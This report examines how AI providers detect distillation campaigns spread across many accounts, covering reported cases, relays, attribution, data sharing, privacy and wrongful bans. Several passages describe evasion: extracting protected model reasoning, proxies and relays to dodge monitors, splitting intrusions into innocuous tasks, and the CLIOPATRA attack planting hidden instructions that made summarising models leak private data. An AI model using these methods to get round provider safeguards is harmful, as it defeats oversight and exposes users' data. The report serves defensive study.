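Suppose only 20 of the 4,094 schedules give an increase at least as large as the real one. If the groups were unconnected, the probability of a result that extreme would be 20/4,094, or about 0.5%. Holidays, news and changing interests cannot distort the test, because none of them depends on the provider's coin tosses. The test also doesn't need past traffic free of misuse for comparison, so a campaign cannot weaken it by growing slowly.

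In simulations with WildChat accounts, the test detected every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the slowed group. Campaigns that did not move their work lost 40% of their output. In 120 simulations without a campaign, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level.

The main problem is that honest teams also move work between accounts. Khilar simulated a team of twenty accounts that shared a list of tasks, with half of the accounts in the slowed group. When those accounts slowed down, the others took over their work, and the test raised an alarm in 82% to 98% of runs. The coin tosses can prove that two groups are connected, but not whether the connection is legitimate.

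The test would also harm customers unconnected to the campaign. In populations of about 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, Khilar estimates that the provider would slow between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. These customers would have poor service for about half of a twelve-week period, and a distiller could finish collecting data in the meantime.

The November paper describes a much milder version that can give a result in under an hour. The provider tosses a coin for each answer and, on heads, delays the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If a worker is waiting for that answer, its next request will also arrive slightly later, even if it comes through another account. The delays added an average of 76 milliseconds per answer. In tests on a small server, the method linked separate halves of several simulated campaigns, with about a 1 in 2,000 probability of coincidence,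 the lowest the test could report. The method did not reliably link campaigns whose software waited before sending the next request.

The delays linked the legitimate company's accounts just as clearly. A provider can rule out many such cases by checking whether one customer pays for all the accounts. This check does not help with resellers or teams that share accounts under different names, so staff would have to ask those customers what they are doing.

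## Campaigns that AI companies and governments have reported

Providers can study real colluding accounts, which outside researchers have to simulate. Since February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on several distillation campaigns that they attribute to Chinese AI developers. The table lists the cases for which both the number of requests and the number of accounts are public. The averages are the number of requests divided by the number of accounts.

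| Case | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account | What the requests or accounts had in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July 2026 case | 16,000 | over 4,000 | 2 days | 4 (2 a day) | The same way of extracting hidden reasoning |
| Moonshot's relay to Claude | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 (6 a day) | One relay network |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 270 (13 a day) | Replayed conversations of Xiaomi's own users |
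| Alibaba, first allegation | over 28.8 million | nearly 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 (26 a day) | Probably the fixed prompt below |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 (280 a day) | Requests to clean up captured reasoning |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | 860 | One fixed prompt |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | over 16 million | about 24,000 | Not stated | 670 | Repeated prompts, payment methods, timing, metadata |

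The last row comes from Anthropic's February post. The figures for Moonshot's relay, Xiaomi, Zhipu and Alibaba's busiest day come from Anthropic's September report. CyberScoop reported OpenAI's figures, and the headline of *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) gives the same totals. The first Alibaba figures come from a letter Anthropic sent to the US Senate's banking committee on 10 June, according to *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Writes To Elizabeth Warren, Tim Scott, Accuses Alibaba* (2026) reports that news outlets that saw the letter put the number of accounts at "nearly 25,000".

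In September, Anthropic attributed a much larger total to Alibaba, more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. The figure of 3,500 accounts covers only the busiest day, as ThePrint also reported. Dividing 151 million by 3,500 gives about 43,000 exchanges per account, which is too high because one of the campaign's two main pools alone had nearly 5,000 accounts.

The two Alibaba totals cover periods that overlap by about five weeks. If both are complete, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic may instead have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter, in which case the June total was too low.

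### Which campaigns kept each account quiet

Only two of the campaigns in the table kept the average number of requests per account as low as an ordinary user's. The accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about 39 requests a week, close to the 33 a week that Khilar chose for simulated colluding accounts to match typical chatbot users. The accounts in OpenAI's case sent about four requests each over two days. A per-account request limit low enough to catch either campaign would also have stopped many ordinary customers.

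On Alibaba's busiest day, by contrast, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds around the clock. Few people could do that by hand, although a legitimate customer's software could.

Averages can also hide large differences between accounts. Anthropic's February total combines about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The other two companies' accounts averaged fewer than 600.

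According to CyberScoop, the campaign OpenAI reported began with low-level activity on 1 July, rose to 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July, and involved 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation. OpenAI dates the "earliest observed activity" to the first week of July. The company may have noticed this activity then or found it later in old records, so detection did not necessarily take the full four weeks between the first activity and the disruption.

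Each account sent few requests, but they were unusual attempts to make the model write out its protected reasoning, the internal record of how it works through a task. OpenAI hides this record from users. Suppose one honest account in 100,000 ever sends such a request. A provider with ten million accounts would expect about 100 of them to do so, and 4,000 in two days would stand out even if the provider had not linked any accounts. This kind of count would not work for the invoice fraud, because its requests are too common.

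The provider also has to know which requests to count. OpenAI called the method novel, so its monitors may not have been set up to detect it at first. Once they were, a per-account monitor could also have flagged an account after a single attempt.

### Prompts, payments and timing as evidence

Alibaba's requests had the clearest fingerprint. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before it answered, and Alibaba turned the results into training data. A provider can search any amount of traffic for fixed text like this, as network defenders searched for the number 54321 that ZMap put in its packets.

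ZMap's developers could remove their number without affecting how the program worked. Alibaba's operators could reword their prompt, but they would still have to ask for the reasoning in a form their software could extract, and Claude's answers would still contain the tagged reasoning. A monitor that compares prompts by meaning, or also checks the answers, could therefore still recognise the reworded template.

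Honest developers also ask models to set out their steps between tags, so such a request is weak evidence by itself. It is much stronger evidence when thousands of seemingly unconnected accounts use exactly the same wording. The operators had made other links harder to find by using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections, for their first pool of accounts. A provider that compared only payment cards and network addresses might have missed much of the campaign.

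In February, Anthropic described a looser set of clues: a large volume of requests in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content useful for training a model. A prospective customer running a benchmark can also produce the first two, and the content might not distinguish the benchmark from distillation, since developers often train and test models on similar questions.

Payments and timing helped link DeepSeek's accounts. Anthropic interpreted their synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which software distributes requests so that no account handles too many. DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest of the three, so its volume would have helped least in finding it. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a coordinated operation because it used several types of account and several routes to the model.

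Timing was also a clue in MiniMax's case. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Many honest customers also try a new model on its first day, so a switch by one account is weak evidence. The evidence that accounts were linked would be much stronger if thousands of them had always used the old model in the same way and then switched within the same few minutes, but Anthropic did not publish that level of detail.

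Closing accounts can reveal other accounts in the same campaign. After Anthropic banned the first Alibaba pool, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. A provider can watch for accounts that become busy just after it closes others, much as Khilar proposed slowing some accounts and watching the rest. A single ban is weaker evidence than Khilar's coin tosses because something else may have changed on the same day. The provider also has to act quickly. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

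The operators' other work probably revealed some of their identities. Anthropic reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop its internal infrastructure for building models. Another Chinese company, SenseTime, used Claude to write the software for its distillation project. Zhipu's employees moved to an older Claude model because they thought its protections were weaker. These details most likely came from the text of requests. Port-scan packets contain no comparable information about the sender's plans.

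### Campaigns whose parts looked harmless

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group against about thirty organisations. The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as scanning a system or testing a password, and presented them to Claude as routine security work. It stored the results and combined them across sessions, so no single task showed the whole intrusion. At the campaign's peak, however, the software made thousands of requests, often several a second.

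According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, every type of attacker the company investigated has since adopted this way of working, including lone individuals. Free programs now automate much of it, so a similar division of tasks is weaker evidence that two intrusions are related. They may share only a public program, just as two unrelated scans may both use ZMap.

The same report describes a fraud that no single conversation would have revealed. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, they exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and neither the payments nor the deception appeared in the conversations. The studio used what Anthropic calls a fleet of throwaway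 organisations, and most of its accounts came from Chinese relay networks. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts with general checks for account abuse.

Anthropic measured both campaigns by their targets or victims, so neither appears in the table. ScopeCreep, whose operator abandoned each account after one conversation, is still the clearest reported example of a task split across accounts with little activity on each.

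### Relays with many customers

Anthropic describes how Moonshot used a relay to forward its own customers' requests:

1. A customer sent a request to what appeared to be one of Moonshot's Kimi models.
2. Moonshot silently passed it to Claude through one of 5,380 accounts in a relay network. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.
3. Moonshot showed the customer Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it.
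4. It saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

The customers had different aims. One asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Another was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. A provider would have misunderstood both customers if it had treated all 5,380 accounts as one operator with one aim.

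DeepSeek forwarded requests too, but only from selected customers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek checked incoming requests for signs of coding programs such as Claude Code, then sent some of those customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. Forwarded requests from real Claude Code users would look much like those of Anthropic's own customers, because the same program produced both.

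Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify relay accounts, so it did not have to recognise these relays from their requests alone.

A relay can also serve several organisations at once. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool apparently carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well. Suppose a relay runs 5,000 accounts for three AI companies and 2,000 private customers. The accounts share payment cards, network addresses and working hours because the relay's staff open them. A linking method would be correct to group all 5,000 together, since one relay runs them. But if an analyst traces one request to one of the AI companies and attributes the whole group to it, that company is also blamed for the other customers' requests.

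Shared infrastructure therefore identifies whoever runs the accounts, who may not be the person using the model. Anthropic encountered this with the relay account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account's logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used, which connected it to that group. But the request that concerned Anthropic, a grant application for research on poxviruses, came from one customer who had used the account for about an hour. The proxies provided no information about who that customer was.

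To separate a relay's customers, a provider has to group individual requests or conversations instead of whole accounts. A fixed prompt like Alibaba's makes this easier because it can mark one customer's requests even when they pass through shared accounts. The measured size of a campaign also depends on how broadly the provider defines it. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges over ten days in which Zhipu cleaned up captured reasoning, but it attributed more than three million exchanges to Zhipu overall, about four times as many.

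Some AI companies may run relays themselves. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a relay through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The relay sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax ran it to collect exchanges for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for this, since an ordinary reseller might also focus on models that its customers cannot buy directly.

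A distiller may not need its own accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so linking accounts would have led Anthropic only to the original users or the intermediaries.

### Naming the organisation behind a campaign

In February, Anthropic gave general grounds for attributing the campaigns to three companies "with high confidence", and some specific evidence for each:

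- **DeepSeek:** request metadata led to specific researchers at the company.
- **Moonshot:** metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax:** metadata and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing of the campaign matched its public product plans.

Evidence that points to named people is potentially the strongest, because unconnected users would rarely match it by chance. Its strength depends on the metadata, which Anthropic did not publish. A device that only one employee could have used would be convincing, but a name typed into a registration form could be false. The match with MiniMax's product plans is weaker evidence, because AI companies release models often and many campaigns would coincide with some release.

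The September report contains more evidence about what each company did with Claude's answers. For example, Anthropic identifies the versions of Alibaba's models that the reasoning helped to train. For Xiaomi, it relies partly on timing, since most of the distillation began just as a free trial of one of Xiaomi's models was ending. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi used the trial to collect conversations it could replay. Xiaomi would also have had commercial reasons to offer a trial, but the replayed conversations are harder to explain unless whoever sent them had access to Xiaomi's records.

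In its July case, OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related, according to CyberScoop. The size of that cluster is not public, so it could be most of the 15,000 users or a small share. The headline of Downing's article went further and described people linked to Moonshot as spearheading the campaign.

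The extraction method does not identify Moonshot either, because several groups knew of it. Anthropic reports that both Moonshot and DeepSeek used a very similar method on Claude, having the model reproduce protected reasoning from an earlier conversation. Outside researchers also reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. Some of the 15,000 users may therefore have had no connection with the core cluster.

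In April, a White House memo alleged that campaigns had used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", ASIS International reported. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) made a fuller accusation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (which it calls Z.AI). The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, and they advised American companies to compare their records.

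The advisory contains at least one error in its dates. It says DeepSeek copied a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period, in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have copied these two models later.

The agreement between the companies and the agencies is also less independent than it appears. Anthropic says it shares its findings with authorities and other AI companies, and five of the six companies in the advisory also appear in Anthropic's reports. The agencies may have had their own evidence, or they may have relied largely on what American companies told them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Moonshot on the basis of their own records, which is better evidence than one accusation, but they may also have shared findings with each other before reaching their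 conclusions.

### Missing evidence and the other side

CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot. OpenAI told the outlet that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Secrecy can be justified, because an operator who learns which trait exposed a campaign can remove it from the next one, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether an attribution is careful or a guess.

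The accusers also have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and both support export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic presented its February findings as an argument for those controls. This is a reason to want someone else to check the records, though it doesn't make the accusations false.

The published accounts contain little from the accused companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but its article includes no reply. Anthropic's descriptions of the distillation cases include no replies either.

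Some Chinese commentary objects to how the accusers judge distillation. In May 2026, Fudan University (2026) called distillation a widely accepted industry technique and put the American accusation of "intellectual property theft" in quotation marks. Anthropic and the US agencies also accept the technique, but they object to copying without permission. Anthropic also objects to the use of false identities and stolen payment cards. Showing that distillation is normal therefore does not establish who opened the accounts.

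### Missed campaigns and false alarms

Published cases include only campaigns that a provider detected and chose to report. Anthropic describes its own cases as notable and novel examples, not as typical misuse. Researchers cannot calculate recall from published cases, because nobody knows how many campaigns the providers missed. The cases are also skewed toward campaigns that providers' detection methods can find. A provider that searches for repeated prompts will mostly find campaigns with repeated prompts, so an operator who sends three varied requests from each account is less likely to appear in a report.

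False alarms are just as hard to assess. On 20 November, OpenAI published a paper on its defences against distillation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news article, OpenAI now takes action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts that it has linked by their requests and account details. The article notes that the paper gives no figure for how often OpenAI wrongly blocks legitimate requests. If OpenAI closed 10,000 accounts in a week and 1% of the closures were mistakes, 100 customers would lose their accounts, but the published total would still be 10,000.

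日本時事新聞 also reports that Anthropic put its rate of wrongly blocked legitimate requests below 0.1% in October. That figure is for classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning, so it does not measure how often Anthropic links an innocent account to a campaign.

The owner of an account labelled fraudulent may have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, relays often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies or individuals. In a separate case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a provider that linked the attacks to the key's owner would have identified a victim of the theft.

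### Closing the weakness itself

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI, besides banning accounts, fixed the flaw that the July campaign had exploited. The flaw let users move encrypted reasoning into another conversation and have the model transcribe it. OpenAI then tied reasoning in its GPT-6.2 models to the conversation that produced it. According to 日本時事新聞, the system discards later reasoning if someone changes an earlier part of the conversation. It also stops older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

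OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models that tried to extract reasoning and adapted to the responses. They obtained reasoning about earlier questions in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with the protections it had at its September release, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Their success rate for the question the model was currently answering fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and several defences had changed, so the tests don't show how much of the drop came from tying reasoning to its conversation.

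These defences do not depend on linking accounts. At a success rate of 54%, 16,000 attempts would succeed about 8,600 times. At 0.2%, they would succeed about 32 times, whether they came from one account or 4,000. Banning accounts had not given the same protection. OpenAI had disrupted the campaign by the end of July, but the model it released in September was still vulnerable to this kind of attack.

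Anthropic has made similar changes. According to the company, Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, and since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts cannot alter the parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning.

A provider can close a weakness like this because honest customers do not need the hidden reasoning. It cannot withhold ordinary answers, though, and a distiller can still learn from those. 日本時事新聞 describes an OpenAI experiment that tested models on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. At the setting that allowed the most reasoning, a model trained on summaries of another model's reasoning scored 26.2%, and a model trained on the full reasoning scored 36.0%. When OpenAI allowed much less reasoning, the model trained on summaries did better, with 18.0% against 13.6%.

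## Sharing records between companies, and the cost to ordinary users

A provider that links every colluding account on its own service may still find only part of a campaign. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, the Chinese companies in their advisory deliberately spread requests over several providers and platforms, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one.

Khilar's square-root formula gives a rough estimate of how much an operator gains by splitting a campaign across providers. In the earlier example, a campaign could hide about 51 extra maths requests at one provider. Across four providers with similar traffic, it could hide just over 200 in total if each watched only its own service, but about 103 if they combined their counts. The calculation assumes that all four already know which accounts to watch, and finding those accounts is usually the hard part.

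### What each company can see

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours sanctions against distillers, sorts the evidence into four kinds: prompts and answers, the customer's identity, the network address, and behaviour over time. A model's developer receives more or less of this evidence depending on how the customer reaches the model. Some customers use a routing service, which offers one interface to many companies' models and sends each request to the one with the best price or performance.

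| Route to the model | What the model's developer sees | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct account | All four kinds of evidence | Nobody, for this route |
| Cloud platform, such as AWS | Little or nothing | The cloud company |
| Commercial routing service, such as OpenRouter | The prompts it receives, but often not who sent them | The routing service |
| Routing software on the customer's own machine | Its own share of the requests | The customer |
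| Relay | The prompts, under the names of the relay's accounts | The relay, if anyone |

AWS promises customers not to pass their prompts or the answers to the companies that made the models. This protects every honest business that uses the platform, but it also means that a campaign to copy Claude through AWS may leave no text in Anthropic's records. AWS could search for the campaign itself, but CNAS argues that cloud companies have less reason to do so, since their business does not depend on any one model staying ahead.

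OpenRouter's records could identify the customer behind a request, but the company is not obliged to share them. Whoever runs the model always sees the prompt, so methods that compare text still work on requests sent through intermediaries such as OpenRouter, even when methods that compare accounts fail.

### How network defenders pooled their records

*Collaborative detection of coordinated port scans* (Baldoni, Di Luna and Querzoni, 2013) studies an operator who scans several organisations' networks using many machines that each send very few probes. In its design, each organisation runs its own sensors, which send alarms to a shared system. According to the project page, Sapienza University of Rome's *CDCPS*, the system finds groups by treating each alarm as a point, connecting similar alarms, and regularly dividing the resulting graph into clusters.

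In a recorded demonstration, the system grouped all the alarms from one operator into a single cluster. When two more operators scanned some of the same targets, it at first mixed machines from different operators, then separated them. Baldoni and colleagues concluded from tests on real network traffic that organisations had to collaborate to detect coordinated scans accurately and to tell apart groups that scanned the same targets at the same time. AI companies have a similar problem when several distillers want the same capability.

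Companies that share only alarms can miss activity that doesn't look suspicious to any one of them. Lodi, Aniello and colleagues (2013), in *An Event-based Platform for Collaborative Threats Detection and Monitoring*, pooled packet records instead. One of their tests counts the connections that a source starts but never completes, and treats more than two as suspicious. If a source leaves one incomplete connection at each of three banks, no bank has an alarm to share, but the pooled records show all three connections. Their platform looked for single machines, but sharing only alarms would also miss the invoice fraud if the fraudster used three AI providers, because none of them would have raised an alarm.

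Packet records are also more sensitive than alarms. Lodi and colleagues therefore gave each member a gateway that can filter the data and disguise sensitive fields before it leaves the member's network, under a contract that all members sign. In the port-scan version, they assumed that members trusted one another, but competing AI companies may not.

Defenders may need only a few partners and a little data. Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi (2005) examined logs from about 1,700 intrusion-detection systems, which raise alerts about suspicious traffic. A fifth of the offending addresses attacked more than one network, and these produced over 40% of the alerts. Each network shared its attackers mainly with a fixed group of four to six others, probably because they ran the same software. Exchanging alerts within that group was almost as useful as exchanging them with everyone. The researchers needed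 only the time and source address of each attack to find shared attackers.

The leading American AI providers would form a group of about that size. However, Katti and colleagues could link attacks because the same IP address appeared at several networks. An operator who reaches each AI provider through different home connections leaves no common address, so the companies would have to compare something else, such as prompts or payment details.

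### What AI companies exchange

The main channel for such exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director told the US Congress in June that all six had joined its voluntary sharing agreement, which dates from March 2025 (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* describes three kinds of information that members exchange:

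- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, which may include suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators
- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect distillation. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had also shared information about its July case with groups such as the Forum.

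The three categories do not include customers' conversations or complete account records. A technical indicator could still be a customer's network or email address. The channel is private, so outsiders cannot check how often that happens.

The US agencies want companies to go further and correlate activity across model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. The Forum includes three large cloud companies but no routing service. xAI was not a member in June either, although the advisory lists its Grok models among those that Chinese companies copied. CNAS recommends adding xAI and the routing services.

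American law may limit what companies can exchange. Competitors that share information risk breaking antitrust law, although the government said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. The Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of customers' messages and records. It makes an exception for disclosures that protect a provider's own rights or property, but according to CNAS, it is unsettled whether this covers regular exchanges across an industry. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law and export controls.

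CNAS proposes that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Identical texts give identical hashes, so two companies can discover that they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. But with an ordinary hash, changing one letter gives a completely different code. Alibaba's software added the same instructions to many different questions, so hashes of the whole messages would not have matched. The companies would first have to isolate the repeated instructions, as Ghiëtte and Doerr did with the fixed part of scan payloads.

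A hash also protects privacy less than it may seem to, because anyone who can guess a text can compute its hash and check for a match. And a match may be innocent, since two evaluators who run the same public benchmark at different companies would produce thousands of identical hashes.

### Records that companies do not keep

Companies can pool only the records they still have. OpenAI's default limit for API logs is 30 days, while the first campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba lasted 45 days. A provider with a 30-day limit would delete the text of the earliest requests before such a campaign ended. Slow statistical tests take even longer, about eleven weeks for one of the weak detectors in the earlier calculations. A provider can keep a weekly score for such a test after deleting the text, but it cannot search the deleted prompts for a template it discovers later.

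OpenAI previewed a system for customers whose content it does not retain. The system would help OpenAI notice misuse on its own service, but it would give other companies little to compare with their own records.

Longer retention would help with both problems, but almost all of the additional text would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

### Clio: studying use in aggregate

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes Anthropic's system for studying conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises what each conversation is about. The system then uses embeddings to group similar summaries, and another model gives each group a title and a short description. Analysts see only the groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

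The system has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The model that summarises conversations has instructions to leave out private details.
2. The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes the groups also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. A further model reads the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

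Clio reproduced the true categories of 19,476 synthetic conversations with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions in a check based on 5,000 real conversations.

Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a coordinated network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Staff have to identify accounts to ban them, so this work needs weaker privacy protection. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* explains that the company uses a different version of Clio for safety, and that staff can link its results back to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see those results.

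The second privacy layer hides groups with few accounts. This protects small businesses and families, but it hides small campaigns from detection too. The published usage results also leave out business customers and everyone who uses the API, which large distillers would probably choose.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outside researchers. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). They saw only categories and percentages. When a category revealed misuse, Anthropic passed the aggregated data to its enforcement team.

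Hiding the conversations also made errors hard to notice in the pilot. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the text, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A misleading category does limited harm in a research report, but it could lead to wrongful bans if staff used it to select accounts.

### Leaks from pooled systems

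Collecting many people's conversations in one system also creates a new place from which private information can leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat. Their attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the person's disease by planting similar conversations that the system would group with the target's. The planted text contained hidden instructions that made the models repeat the private details in the group's description.

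The attack recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases, and its confident answers were almost always right. It succeeded on fewer conversations when the system analysed a larger collection. The minimum group size gave little protection because the attacker supplied the rest of the group. A rule that counts accounts works only if different accounts belong to different people, so it fails when one attacker controls several of them.

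Attacking the real system would be much harder. If Anthropic analysed one conversation in a thousand, the attacker would have to plant about a thousand conversations for each one analysed, and the target's conversation would probably not be in the sample. Outside auditors from Imperial College London could not identify any users in the data from Anthropic's pilot. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study's design and plants conversations in advance. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filters will be enough without a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematical limit on what the output can reveal, and cite another system, URANIA, that has one. Tamkin and colleagues had considered such guarantees difficult to apply to written descriptions.

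A database for linking accounts would be a more attractive target than Clio's summaries, because it would have to store the names, addresses and payment details that Clio is designed to remove.

### What correlation costs lawful users

A cross-account monitor has to examine everyone, because its baseline for normal behaviour comes from ordinary users. Correlating records between companies would extend this scrutiny. Someone might use one provider at work and another, under a different email address, for questions about an illness. If the companies compared payment cards to find misuse campaigns, they could also link this person's two accounts.

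Wrongly linking accounts is most likely to harm people who have good reasons to act alike, such as school classes, offices that share a payment card, evaluators running benchmarks, and safety researchers who test a model's refusals from several accounts. Broad rules for linking accounts make this worse. Katti and colleagues found that comparing ranges of neighbouring addresses linked only slightly more attacks than comparing single addresses, and they warned that blocking a whole range would cut off innocent users.

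Sharing can also spread one company's mistake to the others. Suppose three providers each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless accounts, independently, and each also acts on the others' flags. A customer of all three then has about a 0.3% chance of losing every account. If they acted only when at least two flagged the same customer, the chance would fall to about three in a million. Real errors are not independent, though, because a class that looks like a campaign to one provider will probably look like one to the others. The stricter rule would also miss campaigns that only one company can detect.

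Some penalties are hard for customers to notice. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. A research group that a provider had wrongly linked to a campaign might receive worse answers for months, blame the model, and never appeal because it didn't know it was being penalized.

### Appeals and what they reveal about errors

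Customers who lose their accounts know it, and Anthropic lets them appeal. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July 2026 editions of its successor, *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from a blog post that quotes the company, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
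|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned accounts less accurately, or granted appeals more readily. The figures cover every reason for a ban, including use from an unsupported country, so they don't show how many people lost their accounts because they were wrongly linked to other accounts.

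They also do not give the overall rate of wrongful bans. If Anthropic judged the appeals correctly, at least about 42,000 bans were wrong. If banned users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because an operator with thousands of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal.

An appeal may also come too late to prevent harm. The same blog post mentions reports of whole companies losing access to Claude, which could stop an office's work until someone reviews the case. If a second provider has acted on the same evidence, a successful appeal to the first does not restore the account with the second. Companies that share indicators would therefore have to share corrections too.

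### Ways to limit the harm

Having a person review each ban before it takes effect would prevent some mistakes but be expensive. Anthropic's 11.4 million bans amount to about 63,000 a day. At five minutes each, they would occupy more than 650 reviewers working eight hours every day. If linking sorted the accounts into groups of 100, and a reviewer spent half an hour on each group, about 40 people would be enough. They would also have more context than a single account provides, such as whether all the accounts belong to one school. But each mistaken ban would close 100 accounts.

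Companies can also limit what they share and how long they keep it. Katti and colleagues needed only times and addresses, so providers could exchange a few indicators without sharing conversations. Lodi and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which a trusted third party compares the data and releases only results that meet an agreed condition, such as the address of a confirmed attacker. Companies could delete network addresses quickly, because attackers in Katti and colleagues' data usually reached the next network within minutes, and an old address may have passed to someone else. Payment details and prompt templates stay useful for longer, so deleting them as quickly would reduce recall more.

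A provider could publish error rates without revealing how it links accounts. It could pick 1,000 bans at random and have people who did not make the original decisions investigate them thoroughly. If 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a margin of about one percentage point. For 11.4 million bans, that would mean roughly 130,000 to 330,000 mistakes, a far narrower range than the appeals allow. Separate samples of bans based on linking would show whether classes, offices and researchers are wrongly banned disproportionately often.
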